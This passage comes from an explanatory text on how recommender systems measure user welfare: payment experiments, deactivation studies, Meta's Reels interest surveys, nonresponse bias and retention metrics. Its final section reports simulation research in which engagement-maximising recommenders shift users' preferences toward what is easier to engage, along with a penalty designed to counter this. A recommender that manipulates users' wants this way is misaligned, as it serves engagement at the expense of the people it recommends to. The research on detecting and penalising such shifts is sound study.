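A proper test would rank real feeds by users' own ideals for months and measure outcomes in some way other than asking the ideal question again. It would need many participants because, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 12,500 people in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, roughly five times as many as in the main comparison of actual and ideal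 recommendations.

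## Experiments that pay people to leave social media

In the article experiment, people said what they would pay for a service that was not for sale. Economists who estimate the value of social media prefer to ask how much a person would need to be paid to give up a platform for a few weeks, and then pay some people to do so. The answer is a stated preference, but it is close to a real choice because naming the wrong number can cost the person money.

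### A rule that rewards honest answers

The usual rule, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, separates the price a person names from the payment they receive. Suppose \$50 is the least Maria would accept to leave Instagram for four weeks. She names a price, and a computer then draws a random offer between \$0 and \$200. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she leaves Instagram and receives the whole offer. Otherwise, she keeps Instagram and gets no money.

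If Maria asks for \$80 in the hope of a better deal and the offer is \$60, she misses a deal that would have left her \$10 better off. If she asks for \$30 and the offer is \$40, she has to leave for \$10 less than Instagram is worth to her. If the offer does not fall between the amount she names and \$50, the lie makes no difference. Naming \$50 is therefore never worse than naming another amount and is sometimes better, so economists call the question incentive-compatible.

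The penalty for a small lie is small, though. If all offers are equally likely, asking for \$80 instead of \$50 costs Maria \$2.25 on average. So people have little reason to think hard about how much to ask for, even though the rule removes the reason to exaggerate.

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to someone minus what they pay for it. Instagram is free, so Maria's surplus is the full \$50. But *Do Social Media Platforms Increase Well-Being?* (Sunstein, 2025) cites evidence that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to stop using it. If both amounts are equivalent measures of what access is worth, this gap is another failure of procedure invariance. Incentives for honesty do not remove it, because Maria could honestly demand \$50 to leave and also refuse to pay \$10 to stay.

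### A month without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was \$100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61 per cent who had asked for less than \$102 to deactivate.

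Leaving Facebook for a month raised people's reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, knew less about the news, and held less polarised political views. After the month ended, they still used Facebook less than the control group, and they asked for up to 14 per cent less money to stay away for another month.

People wanted about \$100 to give up Facebook, though by their later reports it had been making them feel slightly worse. The fall in price suggests that some of them had overestimated how much they would miss it, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard measures may overstate consumer surplus. The month away might also have weakened a habit, in which case people's wants changed and their first answer was not a mistake. Either way, after a month without Facebook they still wanted about \$86,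 only 14 per cent less than before.

The well-being questions may have missed some of what people value about Facebook. Someone who uses it to follow a local election may care about being informed without being any happier for it, and the people who left did become less informed. If so, the price could be a better measure than the well-being questions. The experiment also left out everyone who had asked for \$102 or more, who presumably include the people who value Facebook most.

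Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger study for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27 per cent of them \$150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest \$25 to stay off for one. Both groups deactivated, which made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

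The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes the project tested. An effect of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, according to a meta-analysis the study cites.

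The effects may be small partly because people switched to other apps. Phone records showed that other apps took up most of the time people had spent on Facebook and all of the time they had spent on Instagram. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps rather than with time offline. The results also come only from people who agreed to leave for \$25 a week. Most of their friends stayed, so the results do not show what would happen if everybody left together.

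### Separating habit from self-control

Someone might ask a high price to leave social media simply because they find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much more people use social media than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

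Addiction in their model combines habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person uses the app more today than they would have chosen yesterday. A habit is not necessarily bad, since practising the piano can also be habit-forming.

To detect habits, the researchers paid a random group \$2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, their use would have gone back to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

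To detect self-control problems, the researchers let an independently chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. A limit took effect the next day, and people usually could not override it on the spot. Nobody paid them to set one, and someone who expects to stick to their own plans has no use for a limit. Yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, and people would forgo \$4.20 on average to keep the limits for another three weeks.

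Habit makes the self-control problem worse, because an extra half hour tonight increases the temptation tomorrow. Once the model includes this, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. This figure depends on assumptions about how people respond to prices and how fast habits fade. It is probably too low, because the model also assumes that the limits completely solved people's self-control problems. The data predate the spread of short-video feeds to most platforms, and the participants had answered an advertisement. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimate went up.

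The limits are good evidence for the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of overuse. Participants said in a survey that they wanted to use their phones less, and they also restricted their own use. Most kept doing so for weeks.

In *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy paper on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cost each person about \$4.62 over three weeks. The excess use comes to almost 17 hours over that period, so the loss is less than 30 cents an hour. It is small because, in a model like this, people were close to choosing many of the excess minutes anyway. Allcott and colleagues stress that overuse does not make social media harmful on balance, and cite estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with between \$50 billion and more than \$300 billion of consumer surplus a year.

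On these figures, watch time would overstate users' welfare but still be informative, since people would have chosen about two thirds of that time in advance. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent, so a platform that ranks users' welfare by their time would make its largest errors about the second group.

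### Wanting to stay and wanting everyone to leave

A price can also mislead even when the person naming it has perfect self-control and knows exactly what they would miss. Maria may want \$50 to leave Instagram because her friends are on it and she would be left out. Her friends may each want \$50 for the same reason. Their answers can all be honest and correct even if the whole group would be happier without Instagram.

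*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with American college students in the summer of 2023. The researchers asked TikTok or Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks, under three conditions. In the first, everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the same university to leave in return for payment. In the third, the student decided whether all participating students, including themselves, would leave together.

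| | TikTok (371 users) | Instagram (235 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price to leave alone | \$55 | \$47 |
| Average price to leave when others have been asked to leave too | \$39 | \$37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | \$24 | \$6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The usual measure of consumer surplus is the top row, which makes both platforms look valuable. Bursztyn and colleagues explain the difference by dropping a standard assumption, that a product has no effect on people who do not use it. Let $u(1, X)$ be a student's utility from using TikTok when a share $X$ of other students use it, and $u(0, X)$ their utility from not using it. If nobody uses it, utility is zero. The price to leave alone is then

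$$u(1,X) - u(0,X)$$

while the value to the student of TikTok's existence is only $u(1,X)$. The average TikTok user would pay \$24 for everyone to leave, so $u(1,X)$ is −24. Since the price to leave alone is 55, $u(0,X)$ must be −79. The table below works out all four combinations from these averages, on the simplifying assumption that "others leave" means all of them.

| | Others use TikTok | Others leave |
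|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −\$24 | \$39 |
| Student leaves | −\$79 | \$0 |

Whatever the others do, the average student does better by using TikTok. But when everyone uses it, each student is \$24 worse off than if nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to leave would not be enough to solve it, because each student would then gain \$39 by going back.

Students who did not use TikTok provide a rough check on the figure of −79. They would pay \$65 on average for everyone else to leave, so they too seem to feel considerably worse off because other people use it. A fourth group answered the same questions about map apps and, on average, preferred keeping the apps to having everyone stop using them. Therefore, a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones probably doesn't explain the results.

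A platform can raise the price to leave alone by making non-users worse off, so that price can mislead as a welfare target. Suppose TikTok made non-users feel more left out, so that $u(0,X)$ fell from −79 to −99. The price to leave alone would rise from \$55 to \$75, and a company that measured welfare by this price would record a large improvement, even though users were no better off and every non-user was worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which marks out people who don't own one by displaying messages from Android phones in green bubbles. In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*, Donaldson (2026) describes research at UNSW Business School with a similar conclusion, that a platform can keep its users without addicting them if being off the network is even worse than being on it.

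### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

The Instagram result is weaker than the averages suggest. Most Instagram users would not pay for everyone to leave, and the median user would have wanted about \$10 to agree to it. The average is negative because some students strongly disliked the platform.

Which platform looks worse also depends on the question. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, but 60 per cent would pay for four weeks off it together. For Instagram, 57 per cent would prefer a world without it and 46 per cent would pay for the four weeks. Some TikTok users may want a month off together but not a world in which the app never existed.

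The students were also a selected group. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and about 72 per cent of the final sample were women. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent would still have preferred a world without Instagram. Fellow students made up an estimated 60 per cent of participants' mutual friends on Instagram, so even a campus-wide deactivation would have left much of their network in place. This matters if a platform's value comes from particular connections and not from its overall size, as Aral, Benzell and colleagues argue in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025).

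The researchers told students that they would carry out the large deactivation if two thirds of their university signed up. No university reached that threshold, so no campus left, and the researchers acknowledge that the offer came close to deceiving people. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of the deactivation happening at 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely did not value the platform's existence more highly, which suggests that disbelief did not produce the negative values.

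The table is also in some tension with the deactivation experiments. If leaving alone is as bad as the table implies, people who leave alone should feel worse, but on average they felt slightly better. This may be because the studies cover different platforms and ages, or because well-being questions don't pick up a missed invitation. But students may also exaggerate what they would miss. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report on users who were asked why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok. In their earlier paper, they allow that this fear could be mistaken. If it is, trying a month without the app could help some students leave. If it is accurate, each student's preference for staying is well informed, and only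 a change that affects everyone would help.

### Paying for a better ranking

The amount people must be paid to leave a platform reflects the value of everything on it, including friends' posts, groups and event invitations. The designer of a recommender needs to know which of two rankings is better for users, and can't infer that from this amount. The amount people must be paid to give up a particular kind of content is more useful.

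ProMarket describes an experiment in which a browser extension hid rude or hostile posts on Facebook, X and YouTube from some of the 742 participants for six weeks in 2022. Those participants spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook each day. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. The results were mixed, but some of the toxic posts that attracted clicks made people worse off by this measure. Curiosity may explain the clicks, since people can want to know how an argument went without wanting to read more arguments.

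Welfare is easier to infer from choices in shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) reports a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers personalised rankings and others a single ranking based on bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. Neither result proves that they were better off, because searching takes effort and a retailer could also raise sales by promoting more profitable products.

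Donnelly and colleagues estimated a model of how people search, and used it to work out both the retailer's objectives and the effect on consumer surplus. Suppose a shopper puts \$10 worth of effort into searching and finds a \$600 sofa that is worth \$700 to them. Their surplus is \$90. If a better ranking persuades them to look at more sofas, bringing their total effort to \$20 worth, and they find a \$600 sofa that is worth \$760 to them, their surplus rises to \$140. The model subtracts the extra search effort from the benefit of the better match, whereas a social network that ranks by engagement would count the extra time as a success.

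The retailer's ranking put some weight on profit, but personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may have a reason to serve customers well because they want repeat business. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, also finds that a ranking can raise both revenue and consumer welfare, by making people more likely to buy something at all. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* notes in its summary of the experiment that the gains from personalisation were unequal.

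Choice is a more plausible guide to welfare when people shop for something like a sofa. The shopper usually has a purpose, compares alternatives and gives up money, whereas the next video starts without any of this. The shopper also has less reason to buy a sofa just because everyone else has one. That isn't true of every product. Bursztyn and colleagues found in a survey with hypothetical questions that many people would prefer a world without luxury goods.

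The model used to estimate consumer surplus assumes that choices reflect welfare, so the estimate does not test whether they do. If a ranking tempts someone into buying a sofa they regret a month later, the model still counts the purchase as a gain. A retailer could check the estimate against returns and later complaints, which take customers some effort and come after they have used the product.

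## Facebook's interest surveys for short videos

A platform can't run a payment experiment for every video it might recommend, so several platforms ask some users a short question in the feed about one video at a time and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. A well-documented recent example is the User True Interest Survey on Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos.

### From star ratings to questions in the feed

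Recommender systems first used star ratings as a target for prediction. The Netflix Prize, which opened in 2006, aimed to cut the error in predicted star ratings by 10 per cent. AI Engineer's *recommendation systems* points out that a 10 per cent cut in error is not the same as a 10 per cent increase in satisfaction.

In a 2021 post on its recommender, YouTube explains that it added watch time to clicks in 2012 because people often clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they were looking for. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also regretted some of what they watched, so YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. A model predicts ratings for everyone who didn't give one, and YouTube tests it on answers held back from training. YouTube still doesn't want to recommend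 some videos that viewers may find very satisfying, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat.

Pinterest asks people to rate images and trains a model on the ratings to predict an image's visual quality, according to TheNote's *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*. The model helps keep clickbait out, but it predicts how good an image looks to people in general, not how well it suits a particular user.

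By 2024, five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* were using surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their actual answers. Participants had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" but only one option below "good".

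### How Meta extends a few answers to everyone

Meta, which owns Facebook, described its interest survey in an engineering post in January 2026. Lv, Hogg and colleagues had presented the system at a conference the previous September, and their summary in RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* gives the aim as making users feel "this app knows me!" and so keeping them in the long term. The method has four steps:

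1. Every day, the system picks viewing sessions at random and asks to what extent a video the person has just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in who sees the survey and who answers it.
3. It converts each answer to a yes or a no, to reduce noise.
4. A small model learns to predict the probability of a yes. Its inputs include the predictions that the main ranking model already makes about what the user will do, along with features of the user and the video.

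The fourth step addresses the shortage of survey answers. Meta collects thousands a day on a platform with billions of users, far too few to learn each person's tastes from answers alone. But they may be enough to learn how behaviour relates to survey answers. If viewers who finish cookery videos usually say yes and viewers who finish videos of street fights usually say no, the model can give less weight to a prediction that someone will finish a street-fight video, even if that person has never seen the survey. Kleinberg et al. and Agan et al. proposed similar ways to correct behavioural data with a few survey answers.

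The predicted probability then enters the ranking formula. Videos with a high score get a modest boost, and videos with a low score move down. Meta also uses the score earlier, when choosing candidate videos. Viewers' answers therefore determine the interest score, but Meta decides how much weight it gets relative to everything else. That weight may be small. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists ten of the significant predictions behind the ranking, including how long someone will watch and whether they will hide the video. None is a predicted survey answer, although the list is incomplete.

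Converting answers to yes or no avoids having to assume that the steps on a five-point scale are equal, but it treats a video someone loves the same as one they merely find relevant.

The question is also a limited measure of welfare, because people can recognise an interest of theirs without being glad that the feed caters to it. For example, a poker video may match a problem gambler's interests "a great deal". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), which describes a similar system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, says that questionnaire answers directly reflect users' true satisfaction, but this is an assumption, and a doubtful one for Meta's question.

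### Did the surveys improve the feed?

Meta compared the new model with its earlier rules for guessing people's interests, which relied on past engagement with clusters of similar videos. Precision is the share of predicted matches that viewers said did match their interests. Recall is the share of actual matches that the method predicted, and accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. The counts in the table are calculated from Meta's percentages, which imply that viewers said about 393 of every 1,000 videos matched their interests.

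| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted to match, per 1,000 videos | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly predicted to match | 178 | 260 |
| Matching videos missed | 215 | 133 |

The earlier rules were a weak baseline. Predicting "no" for every video would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The survey model is clearly better than either, with an implied correlation of about 0.4 between its predictions and viewers' answers, compared with 0.14 for the rules.

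The new model's precision was 14.9 percentage points higher than the old rules' 48.3 per cent. Precision here describes how well Meta could identify videos that matched users' interests, not how many of the videos in people's feeds matched. Social Media Today reported that the match with users' true interests had risen from 48.3 per cent to more than 70 per cent, but this compares the old rules' precision with the new model's accuracy.

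The evidence on the feed itself comes from a randomised test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. If about 39 per cent of ratings were high to begin with and the 5.4 per cent rise is relative, the share of high ratings rose to about 41 per cent. Meta also says that retention (how many users keep coming back) improved, but gives no figure.

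The better ratings are more informative about users than the extra engagement, because they come from viewers rather than from the model's predictions. But the model had presumably learned to predict answers to much the same question. Meta reports no separate measure of whether people were better off, and such measures are hard to influence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in well-being after a major ranking change in 2018.

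### Correcting for people who do not answer

Suppose half of 1,000 viewers are satisfied, and 4 per cent of the satisfied viewers and 1 per cent of the dissatisfied ones answer a survey. The platform receives 20 satisfied answers and 5 dissatisfied ones, so the survey shows a satisfaction rate of 80 per cent.

The standard correction weights each answer by the inverse of its response rate. A satisfied answer then stands for $1/0.04 = 25$ viewers and a dissatisfied one for $1/0.01 = 100$. The weighted totals are $20 \times 25 = 500$ and $5 \times 100 = 500$, which restores the true figure of 50 per cent.

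No platform can do exactly this, because it doesn't know how satisfied the silent viewers were. It has to estimate response rates from things it records about everybody. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, a related study at Meta, used age, region, activity and how long people had been on the platform. If $x_i$ stands for the recorded traits of person $i$, $\pi(x_i)$ for the estimated chance that someone with those traits answers, and $y_i$ is 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 otherwise, the corrected share is

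$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi(x_i)}{\sum_i 1/\pi(x_i)}$$

where the sums cover everyone who answered. This works if, among people with the same recorded traits, the satisfied and the dissatisfied are equally likely to answer.

Weighting answers by the inverse of the response rate fails when the decision to answer depends on something unrecorded that is related to satisfaction. Suppose the platform records only whether people are frequent or occasional viewers, and half of each group is satisfied. In both groups, satisfied viewers answer 4 per cent of the time and dissatisfied viewers 1 per cent, perhaps because irritated people swipe the survey away. Both groups then have a response rate of 2.5 per cent, so every answer gets a weight of 40, and the estimated share of satisfied viewers stays at 80 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent.

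The usual check, comparing recorded traits, would not catch the error. Bakhshi and colleagues made this comparison after weighting and found differences of less than 0.1 standard deviations. In the example, the people who answered have the same mix of frequent and occasional viewers as everyone else, so the check would show no difference. A better test would be to pay a random group to answer and see whether measured satisfaction falls as the response rate rises. Meta lists bias in survey sampling and delivery among the problems it still has to reduce.

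Biased answers may still be good enough for ranking. If 4 per cent of satisfied viewers and 1 per cent of dissatisfied viewers respond, a video that satisfies half its viewers appears to satisfy 80 per cent, and one that satisfies 20 per cent appears to satisfy 50 per cent. Both figures are too high, but the videos are still in the right order. The order can be wrong when the bias differs between kinds of video. At these response rates, a comedy clip that satisfies 40 per cent of its viewers scores 73 per cent. If a political clip satisfies 60 per cent, and its satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally willing to answer, it scores 60 per cent and ranks below the comedy clip.

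### Which viewers bear the errors

Even with unbiased answers, the model will sometimes be wrong about what a person likes, and these errors can harm some groups much more than others. In the earlier example based on Haupt's analysis, a signal that was equally noisy for pop and jazz lovers led a recommender designed to benefit users to play pop to everyone. Haupt also analyses signals that vary continuously, which shows what happens as measurement gets worse.

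Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of users. For each user, the system observes a single number, equal to 0 (minority) or 1 (majority) plus a normally distributed random error. It then recommends whatever is more likely to suit that user. The table is calculated from these assumptions.

| Standard deviation of the error | Minority users who get what they want | Majority users who get what they want |
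|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 19% | 97% |

As the error in the signal grows, the system relies more on the fact that most people belong to the majority, so a larger share of the harm falls on the minority. With the largest error in the table, the minority is a fifth of all users but about 87 per cent of those who don't get what they want. An average across all users would hide this, because 81 per cent of them still get what they want. Because the minority bears most of the harm, better measurement helps it most. This fits Meta's report that its survey model led to more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

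The inequality can also go the other way. Haupt proves that when the errors are not symmetric, the share of recommendations that go to minority content can be anything from zero to twice the minority's share of the population. Suppose there are 900 pop lovers and 100 jazz lovers, and the system labels all the jazz lovers correctly but also labels 99 pop lovers as jazz lovers. Slightly more than half of the 199 people with the jazz label want jazz, so the system recommends jazz to all 199. Every jazz lover is happy, but 11 per cent of the pop lovers get the wrong music.

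This would require the system to measure the minority's tastes more accurately than the majority's. A small model trained on everybody's answers seems more likely to do the opposite, since it mostly learns what the majority's behaviour means. If most people finish videos they like, but one group often finishes videos in order to criticise them, the model will overestimate how much that group likes them. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms found that the same survey model performed differently across users and across topics such as cats and politics, and that platforms might need to collect extra answers where it did badly. Meta also says it needs to serve people with little engagement history better.

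### A question chosen because it predicts return

Bakhshi and colleagues propose asking people how likely they are to come back to the platform for "more posts like this". They call the answer retentive relevance, and they tested it by checking whether it predicted what people did next.

The researchers collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each of three questions, in 18 countries, in December 2024 and January 2025. They first built a model that used a person's last 28 days of activity, what they had done that day and how they had reacted to the video to predict whether they would return to watch videos the next day. Then they added the person's answer to one of the questions as another input.

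| Information used | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Plus "How likely or unlikely are you to return…?" | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. The question about interests, the one in Meta's interest survey, added almost nothing. This is compatible with Meta's claim that ranking by interest improved retention, because a feed with more interesting videos can bring people back even if their survey answers add little to what their history already shows about what they will do tomorrow.

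Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict users' answers to the question about returning and used it to adjust the ranking. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 got a fixed bonus, those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the probability fell, and the rest were not adjusted. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, while "Not interested" taps fell by 2.6 per cent and reports of content fell by 1.36 per cent. The drop in complaints was much larger than the rise in sessions and is better news for users.

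Validating the survey question by whether people come back is circular. The company tries several questions and keeps the one whose answers best predict that people will come back. It ranks videos by the predicted answers, finds that people come back slightly more, and takes this as a sign that the feed has become more valuable to them. No one has checked whether coming back is good for them, so the survey has only given the company a better way to predict engagement.

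Selecting survey questions by how well they predict return can favour the wrong question. Someone who can't stop watching poker videos may correctly say that they are very likely to return for more, while someone whose video showed them how to fix a dripping tap may correctly say that they are unlikely to. Both answers are accurate predictions, but a ranking built on them would promote the poker videos over the repair video. If the poker viewer answered no to "Was this worth your time?" and the other viewer answered yes, that question would measure welfare better even though it predicted return less well.

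Companies also select questions to match measures other than whether users return. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to former Facebook employees, the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. They add that a platform can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Answers to a question chosen this way are not independent evidence that users support the change.

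Two weeks is also a short time to judge retention. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality filters from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less so. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, even a company that cared only about retention would have chosen the wrong feed if it had relied on a short test.

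The 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi and colleagues, said that such surveys could help align AI systems with "users' long-term interests and values". The published version says "stated interests and values" and acknowledges that the results do not establish longer-term effects on users.

### Is leaving a verdict?

A good reply to the charge of circularity is that people who get nothing from a service eventually leave it. Leaving is a decision about the service as a whole, and people are less likely to make it absent-mindedly than to let another video play. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the "active choice" to use a platform. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) report that they face pressure to keep subscribers similar to that on profit-seeking companies, although their personalised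 newsletter is a non-commercial research project.

The reply is stronger when people leave than when they stay. If many people quit after a change to the ranking, the change probably made the service worse for them, at least compared with their alternatives. If they stay, the service may be valuable to them, but they may also stay out of habit or because everyone else does, like many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study. A rise in retention is therefore weak evidence that people's lives are going better, though a fall is still a useful warning.

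Even a decision to unsubscribe can be hard to interpret. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender once asked whether people's true preference is not to have Netflix if serving them what they say they want makes more of them unsubscribe. The engineer also argued that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing, so it should be aligned with its customers as long as they spend their money on what they want.

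The cancellations could have several explanations. People may have asked for uplifting documentaries because they admire them, then found them dull to watch. In that case, their answers were a poor guide to what they would value, and the cancellations were good evidence of that. Or the old recommendations may have kept people watching crime shows they didn't much value, and once those were gone, they noticed that the subscription wasn't worth the price. If so, the new ranking helped them. The model might also have predicted their stated preferences badly, so they never got what they had asked for.

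Retention figures look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, Netflix would have to contact people some months after they cancelled and ask whether they were glad they left, what they now did with their evenings, and whether they would come back for the old recommendations. The deactivation experiments could ask such questions because the researchers stayed in touch with people who were off the platform. A survey in the feed never reaches people who have left, and weighting cannot correct for that because they gave no answers to weight.

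## Simulated recommenders that change what users want

Even honest answers to a platform's surveys come from users whom the feed has already influenced. Someone who has become keen on cookery after months of cookery videos will truthfully say that the videos match their interests. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender shows them. It goes further than a displayed number's effect on the rating a user gives, which may leave their tastes unchanged.

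### A two-period example

Suppose a recommender makes two recommendations to a user who values item A at 0.6 and item B at 0.4. Seeing B once raises its value to 0.9, while A stays at 0.6. Showing A twice is worth 1.2. Showing B twice is worth 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 if the user reports their satisfaction each time, but only 0.8 by their initial preferences. Showing B twice is therefore better than showing A twice by reported satisfaction but worse by initial preferences, even though the user reports honestly throughout.

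A recommender that maximises satisfaction with the next item alone will show A both times. One that plans for both periods will accept a loss of 0.2 in the first to gain 0.3 in the second. Over $n$ periods, showing B every time beats showing A every time if B's value after the first showing is above

$$0.6 + \frac{0.2}{n-1}$$

This threshold is 0.8 for two periods but only about 0.62 for ten, so a longer horizon makes even a small shift worth causing. Researchers call this an incentive to influence users. It exists whenever the highest-scoring policy changes people's tastes, even if nobody at the company wants to change them.

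### Users on a circle

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to study recommenders' incentive to change what users want, because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly to check an estimate against them.

They represent a user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and each item as another direction. An item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. At each step the recommender offers a mixture of items, and the user picks item $x$ with a probability proportional to

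$$(\text{share of } x \text{ in the mixture}) \times e^{\beta \times \text{value of } x}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the user follows their preferences. If $\beta$ is zero, the user picks at random from whatever is there.

The simulated users' preferences then drift, because users expect future recommendations to resemble the latest ones and tend to adopt preferences that such recommendations would satisfy. They resist large changes because, when they evaluate their future choices, they give their present preferences nine times as much weight as the new ones. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

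All the simulated users start with preferences near 130 degrees. The parameter $\beta$, which controls how consistently users choose, has local peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Users at 270 degrees therefore choose the most consistently, which makes engagement easiest to get there. With a random recommender, users mostly drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long horizon drove them to 270 degrees. One trained only on the next choice also moved them towards 270 degrees, but much less strongly. A user with preferences at 130 degrees would value an item at 270 degrees at −0.77.

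### Estimating the shift and penalising it

A real company would want to know about such a shift before releasing a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on records of what past recommenders offered and what users picked. The model infers each user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. To forecast how preferences would change under a new recommender, the company lets it make an offer, has the model simulate the user's choice, adds both to the user's history and repeats. The company has to know how preferences lead to choices, but it doesn't need to know how preferences change over time.

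Carroll and colleagues decide which shifts are unwanted without trying to define good ones. They use two reference points that they consider fairly safe, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for each item the user picks: its value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The table gives the cumulative scores.

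| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement (the first column), but the items users picked had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender did much better on both reference points. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised recommender was trained to increase the total, so its higher total shows that the training worked, not that the total measures welfare.

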